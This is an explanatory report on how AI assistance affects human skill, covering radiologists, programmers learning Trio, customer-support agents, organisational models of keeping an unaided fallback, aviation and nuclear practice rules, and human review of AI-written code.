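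How quickly people must take over also matters. The accountants had months to relearn their work, whereas a pilot with false airspeed readings may have seconds. If a cyberattack takes down a hospital's software, all its radiologists lose it at once, and the hospital can't wait for them to practise working without it.

A radiologist needs much the same skill to notice a bleed that the software missed as to find one without any software. If radiologists lose that skill, a hospital can't count on them to catch the software's mistakes. The hospital could decide that the software is accurate enough to work without this check, but it should then stop treating a radiologist's signature as evidence that the check was done.

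## When staff learn from AI assistance and when they do not

People can also learn from working with a tool. A radiologist who keeps seeing software mark faint bleeds may learn to spot them without it. To find out whether this happens, researchers have to take the tool away and test people again, which many studies don't do.

Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues (2025), in *Upskilling or deskilling?*, asked eight doctors training in radiology to rate lung damage from COVID-19 on 150 chest X-rays. The doctors rated 50 without AI, 50 with AI available on request and 50 with the AI's ratings always on screen. They made smaller errors with the AI and agreed more with one another. Savardi and colleagues call this upskilling, but they describe no later test without the AI, so the study does not show that the doctors learned from it.

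A trainee can score well by copying every answer from a reliable tool, without being able to catch any of its mistakes. A score achieved with the tool therefore can't show that somebody is qualified to review the tool's answers.

An AI tool can raise people's scores while they use it but lower their scores when they later work without it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes a 2025 trial in which Bastani and colleagues gave about 1,000 high-school students help from GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. Students who could get answers from it did 48% better in practice than students without AI, but 17% worse in a later exam that everyone took unaided. Compared with students without AI, those given a version that offered hints instead of solutions did 127% better in practice and about as well in the exam. The hints seem to have prevented most of the harm,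 but they produced no detectable gain in the exam. These results may not apply to adults at work, who know more than school students and have different reasons to learn.

### Engineers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a similar test with working adults. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a Python library (a package of ready-made code) for running several operations at once. Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship programme supported the study, describes them as mostly junior engineers, although more than half had at least seven years' coding experience.

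The programmers had 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio. One printed a message every second while other functions ran, and the other looked up records and handled missing ones. All of them could read instructions and search the web. Half, chosen at random, also had an AI assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write the whole solution. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz on Trio without AI.

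| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average quiz score | 50% | 67% |
| Average time on the programs | About 23 minutes | About 25 minutes |
| Finished the second program | 26 of 26 | 22 of 26 |
| Errors met along the way (median) | 1 | 3 |

The gap in quiz scores was fairly large, at 0.74 standard deviations (p = 0.01). Shen and Tamkin also give it as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. The small saving in time was not statistically significant.

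The AI group fell furthest behind on debugging, or working out why code fails. Shen and Tamkin suggest that the group without AI got better at debugging by fixing their own mistakes. That group ran into more errors from misunderstanding Trio, and the quiz covered the same concepts. The researchers had not planned to break the results down by skill, but the gap is worrying because debugging is the skill engineers most need when reviewing AI-written code.

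### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the programmers' screens and sorted 24 of the AI users into six patterns.

| What people did | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had the AI fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
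| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had the AI write the code, then questioned it about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The people who scored well all used the AI to understand Trio. They didn't have to write the code themselves, since the two highest scorers let the AI write it first. People who retyped the AI's code scored about the same as those who pasted it. Asking a lot of questions didn't help people who only wanted to get the code working.

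Weighted by group size, the average score was 69% for people who used the AI to understand the code, about the same as for people without AI, and 33% for the other AI users. People chose how to use the AI, so these averages don't show that asking for explanations removes the harm. Those who asked about concepts may have been better programmers or keener to learn, and an average based on two people is very weak evidence.

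In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, Goedecke, a software engineer, doubts the finding about time. About half of the AI users spent much of their time retyping the AI's code, and Goedecke calculates that the rest were 25% faster than people without AI. Better models than GPT-4o were also available.

Goedecke accepts that people learn less from a task they hand over, but argues that they might learn more overall by completing more tasks. Someone who learns 75% as much from each task would have to do a third more tasks to learn the same amount. The two minutes in 25 saved in Shen and Tamkin's experiment would allow only about 9% more tasks.

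The experiment may exaggerate the harm in real jobs, because the researchers told participants to work as fast as possible and nobody's job depended on knowing Trio. It may also understate the harm, because participants used a chat assistant, which requires people to do more than an agent that writes and runs code by itself. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) found that students using coding agents could finish tasks without understanding the code.

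Shen and Tamkin gave the quiz straight after the task, so they can't show whether the gap lasts. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) followed 55 participants for 48 hours. Those with AI scored 89% on a coding task, compared with 69% for those without, but they remembered less of the material, and this memory gap was the same at the end. By then, 12 of the 29 AI users couldn't recall a single line of the code they had submitted, compared with 1 of the 26 others.

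### Giving up sooner

People may also become less willing to struggle with a problem after using AI. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three trials that tested this with 1,222 people in the United States. Some, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that would give full answers during 5 to 12 practice problems. Everyone then had three more problems to do without AI. The table excludes people who failed an attention check or couldn't do the basic problems.

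| Trial | Solved after using AI | Solved without ever having AI | Skipped after using AI | Skipped without ever having AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions (305 people) | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, repeated (585 people) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension (168 people) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The 17-point gap in the original fractions trial is probably an overestimate. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three practice problems, but weak participants with AI could meet that requirement by copying its answers. The repeat trial instead used a short test before anyone had AI, and the gap fell to 6 points. That gap was still statistically significant, but the difference in how often people skipped problems no longer was.

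In each trial, the increase in skipped problems was about half as large as the shortfall in solved problems. Up to half of the harm may therefore come from people not trying, though they might have got some of the skipped problems wrong anyway. Participants' pay did not depend on correct answers, so a radiologist with a patient waiting would presumably be less likely to give up.

In the repeated trial, 61% of the people with AI said they had mainly used it to get answers. When they later worked alone, they solved 65% of the problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints or clarification. The two groups had scored about the same on the test beforehand, so a difference in ability is a less likely explanation. But people who had the AI and said they hadn't used it solved 89%, compared with 77% for people who never had it. Both of these groups had practised without help, so how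 people choose to use AI reflects differences between them as well as affecting what they learn.

These trials took about 15 minutes, and Liu and colleagues tested people immediately afterwards. Fan cites a longer trial by Barcaui (2025), in which 120 people studied either with a chatbot or by traditional methods. On a surprise test 45 days later, the chatbot users scored 11 percentage points lower.

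### Customer-support agents during outages

The best evidence that staff learn from AI on the job comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025). It studied 5,172 agents who answered customers' questions by chat for a business software company. An AI suggested replies, which agents could use, edit or ignore. Agents with the AI resolved 15% more issues per hour on average.

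The least skilled fifth of agents resolved 36% more issues with the AI, while the most skilled fifth resolved no more than before and the quality of their work fell slightly. New agents with the AI performed as well after two months as agents without it did after more than six months. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a randomised experiment at the online retailer Alibaba, similarly found that customers' ratings rose most for the weakest agents and fell for the best.

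The software in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study sometimes failed, for anything from a few minutes to a few hours, and they used the outages to see whether these gains lasted without it. Agents who had worked with the AI for only a month handled chats hardly any faster during an outage than they had before they got it, but agents who had worked with it for three months did handle them faster. If they had only been relying on the AI, they should have been no faster than before, or even slower.

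The evidence is fragile, however. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could measure only how long chats lasted during outages, not whether agents solved the customer's problem. The estimates are also imprecise and somewhat odd. When the software was down, chats were 15% to 25% shorter than before the AI was introduced, but when it was working, they were only 10% to 15% shorter. Learning alone can't explain why agents would be faster without the AI than with it, so the chats during outages were probably different in some way.

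Only agents who had followed the AI's suggestions closely from the start got faster during outages. This seems to contradict Shen and Tamkin's experiment, where people who left everything to the AI learned little. The difference may be that an agent who tries a suggested question sees at once how the customer reacts and can use it again in the next chat. A programmer who pastes in working code gets no such feedback, because the code runs whether or not they understand it. The measures also differed, since agents can get faster by picking up a few good habits, while the Trio quiz tested understanding. The agents who followed the AI closely may also have been quicker learners.

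### Training that improved unaided performance

In some trials, learning with AI improved people's later performance without it. Fan describes one by Contractor and Reyes (2026) in which 211 people took a supervised test without AI. Those who had used an AI assistant beforehand scored 0.27 standard deviations higher, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gain was concentrated among people who had asked the AI to explain concepts. People who had used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it.

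Fan also describes a trial by Kumar and colleagues (2026) in which 968 people practised responding with empathy while an AI assessed their attempts and advised them. Their skills improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures. The AI commented on people's work instead of doing it for them, which is the reverse of what most decision-support tools do.

In medicine, *Comparison of artificial intelligence assisted training and traditional learning paths* (Che, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combined 12 randomised trials with 546 people, nearly all of them students or trainees. In the AI-assisted training, people practised on simulators or with simulated patients while an AI labelled anatomy, pointed out mistakes or played the patient. For surgery and other invasive procedures, people trained with AI scored 0.55 standard deviations higher than those taught in traditional ways.

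For diagnosis and patient assessment, the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). Che and colleagues rated this evidence as very uncertain, so it doesn't show that AI training is ineffective for these skills. The gain in procedures is also hard to interpret, because some trials compared AI with an expert teacher and others with studying alone. Learners who studied alone might have improved with feedback from anyone. The review also didn't require the final test to take place without AI.

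A few small studies come closer to the radiologist's work. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* describes a trial in which 12 residents learned to read breast ultrasound. They scored an average of 52 after training with diagnostic software, 54 after training with an expert and 38 after studying alone. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education* describes two trials with medical students. Training with AI made students better at finding hip fractures in one trial, but made no significant difference to how well they read chest X-rays in the other. The hip-fracture students practised on 100 cases and had one thing to look for. The chest X-ray students had only 15 cases, and their software was less accurate because it had to find many different problems. Spotting a bleed in the brain is more like spotting a fracture, so training with AI may help there too.

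These were sessions designed to teach, so they don't show that staff learn in the same way while working through an ordinary caseload.

### Never-skilling and junior posts

Never-skilling is harder to notice than deskilling because the trainee has no earlier skill to lose. Nan Liu of Duke-NUS Medical School in Singapore and his colleagues think that students whose AI supplies the answers may never learn how to reason through a case, when to trust the AI, or how to recognise that they are unsure (reported in Cottingham, 2026, *Charting a Course for AI in Medical Education*).

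*AI In Dental Education* places responsibility on training programmes rather than individual students. If students can pass every stage with AI's help, they can qualify without anyone finding out what they can do alone. Many trainees already use AI with little guidance. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of medical trainees in which 85.5% used AI for clinical decisions, writing or research, and 97.1% had received no formal teaching about it.

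Educators disagree about when to introduce AI. Liu wants students first to show that they can reason independently, and then to practise finding the AI's mistakes. *Flight rules for clinical AI* likewise suggests restricting trainees' access to AI in clinical care until they have basic competence. Students at the University of Cincinnati, by contrast, use AI in exercises from their first year.

People can also fail to acquire a skill because the job that would have taught it no longer exists. Junior staff often learn by doing routine work, and an employer that gives this work to AI may hire fewer of them. Fan cites early studies that found declines in junior hiring at firms adopting AI, although those firms may differ from others in many ways. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who studied customer support, note that a firm might hire more novices because AI makes them so productive, or might develop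 AI that replaces them.

An employer that cuts junior posts saves money immediately, but years later it will have fewer people with enough experience to review the AI's work. It could try to hire experienced staff from competitors, but that won't work if the competitors have made the same cuts.

### What makes learning more likely

People seem to learn more when they attempt a task before seeing the AI's answer. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an experiment by Kumar and colleagues (2023) in which this improved students' learning of mathematics. Fan connects such results to "desirable difficulties", the finding that people often remember more when practice makes them recall things and correct their own errors. Having radiologists judge each image before seeing the AI's answer might therefore help them keep learning, even if it doesn't make today's readings more accurate.

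In several of these studies, people who asked for explanations learned more, but mostly because those who chose to ask differed from those who didn't. Bastani and colleagues' trial is stronger evidence for a related idea because it randomly assigned students to a tutor that gave hints or one that gave answers.

People also need to find out quickly what they got wrong and what to do about it. Fan describes a semester-long trial by Alsaiari and colleagues (2026) with 329 students. The odds that students revised their work were about three times higher when AI feedback gave specific directions than when it only prompted them to reflect.

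Feedback from an AI can also be wrong, and people may keep making its mistakes when they work without it, as they did in the tissue-sample experiments. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* calls this mis-skilling. It is safer to learn from confirmed diagnoses or from an expert who can correct the AI. In *ChatGPT-4o with faculty guidance outperforms AI-only and traditional learning in ultrasonography training*, first-year residents scored highest when they studied with AI and then discussed the material with teaching staff.

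People with prior knowledge can more easily notice when the AI is wrong, but they also have less to learn from it. Guidance that helps beginners can become redundant or distracting once they have the skill, which may be why the best customer-support agents did slightly worse with AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) studied 10,419 users of a competitive programming website. Users whose practice showed stronger signs of reliance on AI improved more slowly, except for those who had also entered elite contests. The contestants may have known enough to use AI well, but the contests may also have selected people who already used it well.

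Prior knowledge also varies within one person's work. A radiologist with twenty years' experience may have seen a rare type of bleed only once or twice. They could learn from the software's explanation as a trainee would, but they would also have as much trouble as a trainee in judging whether the explanation was right.

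## How much unaided skill an organisation should keep

A hospital that uses software to find bleeds will probably plan for its radiologists to take over if the software fails. But the better the software works, the less the radiologists practise without it, so their ability to take over can decline every year even if the plan stays the same. Because training takes time, the hospital has to decide in advance how much unaided skill to pay for.

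### Why a better tool can leave a weaker fallback

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organisation that has to detect one kind of error using its staff and an automated checker. For example, a hospital might use staff and diagnostic software to find bleeds on scans.

The model adds up three amounts of evidence. People with no specialist training contribute 0.25 units, staff contribute more according to their skill, and the checker contributes between 2.25 and 16 units depending on its quality. During an interruption, the checker contributes nothing. If staff wrongly flag 5% of the cases that have no error, the share of errors they detect is:

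detection = Φ(√total evidence − 1.645)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the result into a probability. Applying the formula to staff with one or two units of skill gives:

| Checker | Detection with 1 unit of skill | With 2 units | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (interruption) | 30% | 44% | 14 points |
| Least informative | 59% | 68% | 9 points |
| Most informative | 99.4% | 99.6% | 0.2 points |

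Extra skill is worth very little while the best checker works, because the checker leaves staff almost no errors to catch. The extra skill would be valuable when the checker is unavailable, but the organisation has to weigh that benefit against paying to maintain the skill all the time.

In Gan and Gan's main illustration, staff lose 15% of their skill each period. The organisation can replace it by leaving some routine work to staff as practice or by paying for separate training. It chooses whatever minimises the combined cost of practice, training and missed errors. The checker is unavailable 20% of the time, and each outage lasts about eight periods on average. The table shows what happens when it fails after working for a long time.

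| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Units of skill kept | Detection with checker working | Detection when it first fails | Detection 10 periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

When the most informative checker first fails, the staff who use it miss 78.5% of errors. People with no specialist training would miss 87.4%, so these staff are a weak fallback. They regain most of their lost skill within ten periods because the organisation starts rebuilding it at once.

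The organisation in this illustration foresees the loss of skill and bears the full consequences of every missed error. Over the long run, it misses 8.8% of errors with the most informative checker and 15.0% with the least informative one, so the better checker is worth having. But during interruptions it misses 41.3% with the better checker and 23.0% with the worse one. A hospital could likewise make its patients safer on average but much less safe on days when its software is down.

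An organisation that bears only part of the harm keeps even less skill. With the intermediate checker, an organisation that bears 30% of the harm keeps 0.57 units of skill instead of 2.46, and detects 23% of errors instead of 50% when the checker fails. If patients or individual radiologists bear most of the harm from missed bleeds, the hospital has less reason to pay for practice.

### Setting a minimum

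A hospital could instead require that its radiologists always be able to find a certain share of bleeds without the software. Gan and Gan calculate the cost of setting this minimum at 50%. The minimum adds no cost with the two weaker checkers, because the organisation already keeps enough skill to meet it. With the strongest checker, it raises the total cost per period by about 15%, from 0.701 to 0.807.

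That is still less than half the cost with the weakest checker (1.835). In this illustration, the organisation can have both a good tool and a usable fallback if it buys the better checker and spends a small part of the savings on keeping its staff in practice.

Accepting more false alarms also helps staff catch errors. If staff with the least skill flag 20% of sound cases instead of 5%, they detect 50.6% of errors when the checker fails, up from 21.5%. For radiologists, this would mean sending many more doubtful scans for a second opinion, which works only if someone has time to give one.

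### Allowing for the time that training takes

An organisation that has just enough skill when the tool fails may soon have too little. In a separate example from Gan and Gan, staff need 1 unit of skill throughout an interruption and lose 10% of what they have each period. Training that begins when the tool fails doesn't help until four periods later.

| Periods since the failure | Skill if staff start with 1 | Skill if staff start with 1.372 |
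|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.372 |
| 1 | 0.900 | 1.235 |
| 2 | 0.810 | 1.111 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 1.000 |

If staff lose 10% of their skill in each of three periods, they must start with 1 ÷ 0.9³ = 1.372 units to have the required 1 unit left, or 37% more than the requirement. With the 15% loss in the main illustration, they would need 1 ÷ 0.85³ = 1.63 units. Training already under way before the failure reduces the starting amount needed. If it added 0.1 units each period, staff who lost 10% could start with exactly 1 unit.

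### What the results depend on

Gan and Gan chose these numbers to illustrate the model and did not estimate them from a real workplace. A "period" could be a week or a year. The training calculation is more reliable than the finding that a better checker leads to less skill, because it uses only a requirement, a rate of loss and a delay, while the finding rests on stronger assumptions.

The most important assumption is that staff and the checker provide independent evidence that can be added together. This assumption fails if they tend to make the same errors. It also fails if a better checker makes expertise more useful, for example by pointing out faint shadows that only an experienced radiologist can interpret. In that case, improving the checker could give the hospital a reason to keep more skill.

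The model also assumes that everyone knows when the checker has stopped working. If software starts missing bleeds after a change of scanner and nobody notices, no one will start retraining. The model further assumes that errors are as common during interruptions as at other times, but a faulty update that disabled a checker and introduced new errors would do more damage than the organisation had planned for.

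A hospital would have to measure its own radiologists' skill, which takes many cases. Gan and Gan calculate that a test with 100 errors and 100 sound cases would measure the intermediate organisation's unaided evidence as 2.71 units, with a standard error of about 0.8. Its staff would lose only 0.37 units in one period without practice or training, too little for a single test to detect. The hospital would need to repeat the test or pool results across staff, perhaps using seeded cases.

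### When trained staff can leave

*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models which workers a firm should keep involved in work that an AI does better. Involving them lowers output today but maintains the skill the firm needs when the AI fails. In this model, unlike Gan and Gan's, the workers' skill adds nothing to output while the AI is working.

Workers in this model lose skill when they leave the work to the AI. They learn most from an AI that usually works but sometimes fails, since they need both good examples and practice on their own. The share of the work that must go through a worker to keep their skill steady is:

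share = γ ÷ (γ + φ × failure rate)

γ is how fast skill fades and φ is how fast people learn. With the values from one of the paper's illustrations (γ = 0.3 and φ = 0.5), the share is 57% if the AI fails 45% of the time and 98% if it fails 1% of the time. A very reliable AI therefore makes skill harder to maintain, though the firm also needs that skill less often.

If workers can't leave, the firm involves the least skilled most, because they have the most to learn and the firm only needs them to be good enough to take over when the AI fails. It involves them less as the AI becomes more reliable. If the AI does better work when it functions but fails as often as before, the firm involves them just as much.

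The results change if workers can move to a rival that pays the same wages. Workers then prefer jobs that build their skills, so firms can use involvement to attract them. This favours the most skilled of the workers who are still below the AI's level, because involving them reduces output less and extra skill raises their future wages more.

A firm that builds its workers' skills may lose those workers to a rival. When workers care little about skill-building in choosing a job, firms tend to invest less in it than they would if nobody could leave. In one of Singh and colleagues' examples, one firm involves its workers fully, the other doesn't involve them at all, and workers can then switch firms. The firm that built no skill earns about 4% more per worker (7.732 against 7.465) because it benefits from skills its rival built.

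This result is theoretical and assumes equal wages, and the example shows only that such an outcome is possible. Still, a hospital could reasonably worry about paying for practice that mainly benefits its competitors. A rule that applied to every hospital would reduce that worry.

### Practice rules in nuclear power and aviation

In the United States, an operator at a nuclear power plant must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every calendar quarter to keep a licence active, according to *Conditions of licenses* in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision, including a full tour of the plant, before returning to normal duty.

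An operator could work all those shifts without facing an emergency. Gan and Gan note that operators must therefore also take an operating test every year and practise specified abnormal events, on a simulator where necessary. These requirements may change, because slides from NRC (2026) show that the US nuclear regulator is revising its rules on operators' licences.

Airline pilots must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the type of aircraft they fly within the previous 90 days. eCFR's *Pilot qualification* allows them to do this in an approved simulator, where they can practise without putting passengers at risk. Pilots who miss the deadline must make three supervised takeoffs and landings, including a takeoff with a simulated engine failure. Flying's *Do airline crews have the same recency requirements as GA pilots?* describes simulator sessions as a routine way for relief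 pilots on international flights to requalify.

It makes sense for such rules to count recent practice instead of years of service. Gan and Gan cite a study of 126 airline pilots by Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in which recent flying predicted performance on a manual approach better than total experience did.

But three takeoffs and landings are a poor measure of how much a pilot flies by hand. In January 2013, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airlines, encouraged them to have pilots fly manually more often. *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), an audit by the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, found that the FAA had not checked whether airlines had done so and had no way to determine how often pilots flew manually. The audit also reported the FAA's estimate that automation was in use for 90% of flight time.

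The auditors also cited a 2010 study that scored pilots' manual flying on a five-point scale. Pilots needed a 4 to meet the FAA's standards, but their averages ranged from 2.4 for holding patterns to 3.2 for takeoffs. The audit shows that a regulator can recommend practice for years without finding out whether pilots are getting it. It doesn't show how well pilots fly today, because it is ten years old and airlines have since had to comply with new training rules.

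### What hospitals are trying

*Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026) reported in October that hospitals have begun to safeguard physicians' skills and independent judgement. Banner Health, a US hospital system, scrutinises every AI tool before trainees can use it, according to *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* (Dyrda, 2026).

Singh and colleagues list more specific measures, citing a 2026 article in the medical journal *JAMA* by Keren, Desai and West. Institutions can set aside places where staff work without AI, introduce AI in stages, or require staff to commit to a judgement before consulting it. They can also require staff to handle a minimum number of cases unaided before giving them access. That last measure could prevent never-skilling in trainees, but it does not help a radiologist who qualified twenty years ago and now uses the software every day.

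Experienced staff need continuing practice or tests. In AAMCNews' *Could using AI erode a doctor's ability to think?*, Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, points to the simulator tests that airline pilots must pass every six months and suggests designing AI tools that periodically test or coach the user. Diagnostic software could test radiologists by occasionally hiding its marks on a scan until they have recorded a reading.

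A hospital can also monitor how well staff do on the cases they handle without AI. This works better for departments than for individuals. Endoscopists in the Polish study averaged only 34 unaided colonoscopies each in the later period. With so few cases, chance could easily move one endoscopist's detection rate by 15 percentage points in either direction, so a hospital could not tell a 6-point fall like the one in that study from bad luck.

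Hospitals are still working out which skills to protect. Eric Poon, chief health information officer at Duke Health, raised this as an open question at a conference that Tanner reported on in November, and said "everybody is uncomfortable" when the AI is not there. It is also unclear how much practice is enough. Gan and Gan found no study that establishes how a change in practice affects later unaided detection, or how long training takes to restore it.

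### What practice costs

Practising on real patients without the software can harm them if the software would have helped. Suppose, using invented figures, that a hospital reads 10,000 head scans a year, of which 200 show a bleed. Its radiologists miss 5% of bleeds with the software and 10% without it. The hospital has them read 5% of scans unaided for practice, and the software is down for another 2%.

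| Effect of the practice | Scans affected | Bleeds on those scans | Change in missed bleeds per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients go without the software | 500 | 10 | 0.5 more |
| During failures, radiologists miss 10% instead of 20% | 200 | 4 | 0.4 fewer |
| With the software working, they miss 5% instead of 6% | 9,300 | 186 | 1.9 fewer |

If skill mattered only during failures, the practice would do slightly more harm than good. It is worthwhile in this example because it also helps radiologists catch the software's mistakes on ordinary days. A small benefit on ordinary days outweighs a large one during failures because the software works most of the time. Hospitals don't know how large the everyday benefit is, so it is hard to say how much practice they should pay for.

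The harm from practising without AI also depends on how much the tool helps. AAMCNews describes a Danish study in which experienced endoscopists' detection rate rose by more than 12% with AI. Switching the AI off for practice would have left their patients somewhat worse off, but it would probably have made very little difference to patients of the experienced Norwegian endoscopists, whom AI didn't help. In customer support, the harm is usually milder, since a customer whose agent is practising without AI may only wait longer for an answer.

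Hospitals can avoid most of the risk that unaided practice poses to patients by having radiologists practise on old scans with confirmed diagnoses. They can also have radiologists judge each new scan before seeing the software's result, which gives them practice on real cases while patients still benefit from the software. If judging first adds a minute to each of 10,000 scans a year, it takes an extra 167 hours, or about four working weeks for one radiologist.

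Keeping AI out altogether to protect skills would harm patients far more if the AI improves care. Wachter argues that this choice would not be neutral, because health systems already fail to give patients the quality of care they deserve.

Gan and Gan point out that an organisation may need little or no human reserve if it has another way to cope, such as keeping a second checker, postponing decisions or suspending the service until the first checker is working again. A hospital can't postpone a scan for a suspected bleed, but it can postpone many routine ones, so a small group of well-practised radiologists might be enough to cover an outage. That group would not be enough for everyday review, because every radiologist who signs a report is supposed to be able to find a bleed the software missed.

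## Reviewing AI-written code in open-source projects and AI labs

Unlike radiologists, programmers can test an AI's work by running the code, but they also have far more to check. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers who use AI coding agents, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code the agents wrote.

### One change from request to release

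Suppose a developer asks an agent to add a function to flight-planning software to calculate how much reserve fuel an aircraft must carry. International rules require enough for 30 minutes in a jet and 45 minutes in a piston-engined aircraft, but the agent swaps the two figures. The code runs without errors and looks tidy. Zietsman (2026) planted this bug in a program to test AI reviewers.

The route to release varies between organisations, but it often looks like this:

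| Stage | Who reads the change | Who signs it or gets the call |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The developer may read the agent's plan | Nobody yet |
| Writing | Usually nobody | Nobody yet |
| First check | The developer reads the changed lines, or only a summary and test results | The developer submits the change |
| Second check | A colleague, an AI reviewer or nobody | The colleague, if there is one, approves it |
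| Failure after release | The engineer on call reads it, perhaps for the first time | The engineer on call, then the developer |

In July and August 2025, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers, 12 of whom worked at Microsoft, about how they oversee agents (*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, 2026). The developers put a lot of effort into the request, limiting what the agent could do and agreeing a plan with it, partly so they would have less to review later. They rarely watched the agent work and did most of their checking at the end.

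A second person often plays little part in reviewing AI-written code. Among the about 200 respondents to the survey in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 56% inspected the changed lines, 38% relied on automated tests, 21% on another developer and 12% on another AI tool. The developer who asked for the reserve-fuel function could easily be the only person to read it before release.

If the function later fails, that developer can explain what they asked for but may not know how the code works. One developer in the interviews wanted to make a very small change to an agent's code, such as a different font size, and first spent "quite a bit of time" working out how it worked.

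### The Linux kernel's rule

People all over the world contribute code to the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Contributors add a "Signed-off-by" tag with their name to each contribution to certify that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence.

The Linux kernel's 2026 documentation page *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents from adding the "Signed-off-by" tag because only humans can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin. The person submitting the code must review everything the AI generated, make sure it meets the licensing requirements, add their own "Signed-off-by" tag and take full responsibility for the contribution. Contributors use an "Assisted-by" tag to disclose the AI tool, its model version and any specialised analysis tools, but not ordinary tools such as text editors.

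This makes contributors responsible for mistakes in their changes, even if the agent wrote the faulty part. If a model turns out to make a certain kind of mistake, maintainers can also search for the changes it helped write, provided that contributors disclosed its use honestly. But the tag doesn't show how much of a change the AI wrote.

A signer can follow the rule without being able to find the error. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed a developer who had released a feature in Go, a programming language the developer hadn't known a month earlier, and who said "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." That developer could honestly have met the kernel's requirement to review all the code while missing mistakes that an experienced Go programmer would see at once. Someone who doesn't know the aviation rule could likewise read the reserve-fuel function ten times without noticing anything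 wrong.

Kernel contributors have less excuse for errors than a radiologist with thirty seconds per scan, because they can usually choose how much to submit and hold back code they don't understand. Employees with output targets may not have that choice. If a company copied the kernel's rule without limiting how much code each person had to approve, its signers could become "moral crumple zones", people blamed for failures they had little power to prevent.

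The meaning of "full responsibility" is also unclear. The certification concerns the right to submit the code, and the kernel's licence disclaims any warranty as far as the law allows. In practice, a contributor whose code fails will probably have to explain and help fix it, and may lose the maintainers' trust. The rule does not specify how much responsibility a maintainer shares after accepting the change.

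### How developers check code they didn't write

Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers used four shortcuts when they reviewed an agent's finished work:

- They assumed that the agent had followed the plan they had agreed with it.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code, or read the agent's summary of it.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know.

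All four could let the reserve-fuel error through. The plan might correctly require reserves that follow international rules, and the summary might wrongly describe the code as following them. The tests might check only that the function returns a number.

The developers reviewed code more carefully when more depended on it. One read and approved every line, because colleagues would rely on that developer to know exactly how the code worked. Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype for a demonstration. That approach is sensible as long as nobody later turns the prototype into a product without reviewing it.

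Corrections add to the developer's work because an agent asked to fix one problem may also change other parts of the code, so the developer has to read all of it again. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 55% of respondents had difficulty reviewing large changes or changes across several files, and 51% found it hard to spot problems in code that looked plausible. Only 2% said that reviewing agents' code was generally not challenging.

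*Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 people who used coding agents, nearly all with at least eight years' programming experience. Their most common worries were subtle bugs that pass review (13 people) and losing their understanding of the code (12). Losing that understanding also makes people less likely to notice subtle bugs.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that making agents ask permission more often can cause "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they are approving. They recommend that organisations train staff to recognise fatigue and rotate them out of oversight work. In the *Hedwig* survey, 11 of the 21 respondents wanted agents to check in only at key milestones.

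Farrag (2026), in *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox*, cites data on more than 10,000 developers in which accepted changes rose by 98% while review time rose by 91%. The organisations' software delivery did not improve. Review time may include time that changes spent waiting for a reviewer, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that people read the code more carefully.

### What Anthropic's staff reported

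Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. On average, they said they used Claude, the company's AI model, in about 60% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier, and estimated that it made them 50% more productive. But more than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0% to 20% of their work. Some may have taken the phrase to mean work that needed no checking, and others work that needed only a light check.

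Many staff said Claude had broadened what they could do. Backend engineers built user interfaces, and researchers made their own visualisations. Staff estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened without it.

Some also worried that they would lose the deeper skills needed to write and criticise code, and so become less able to supervise Claude. It took experience to see what was wrong with one of Claude's proposals, which a security engineer described as "really smart in the dangerous way", like something a talented junior engineer might suggest.

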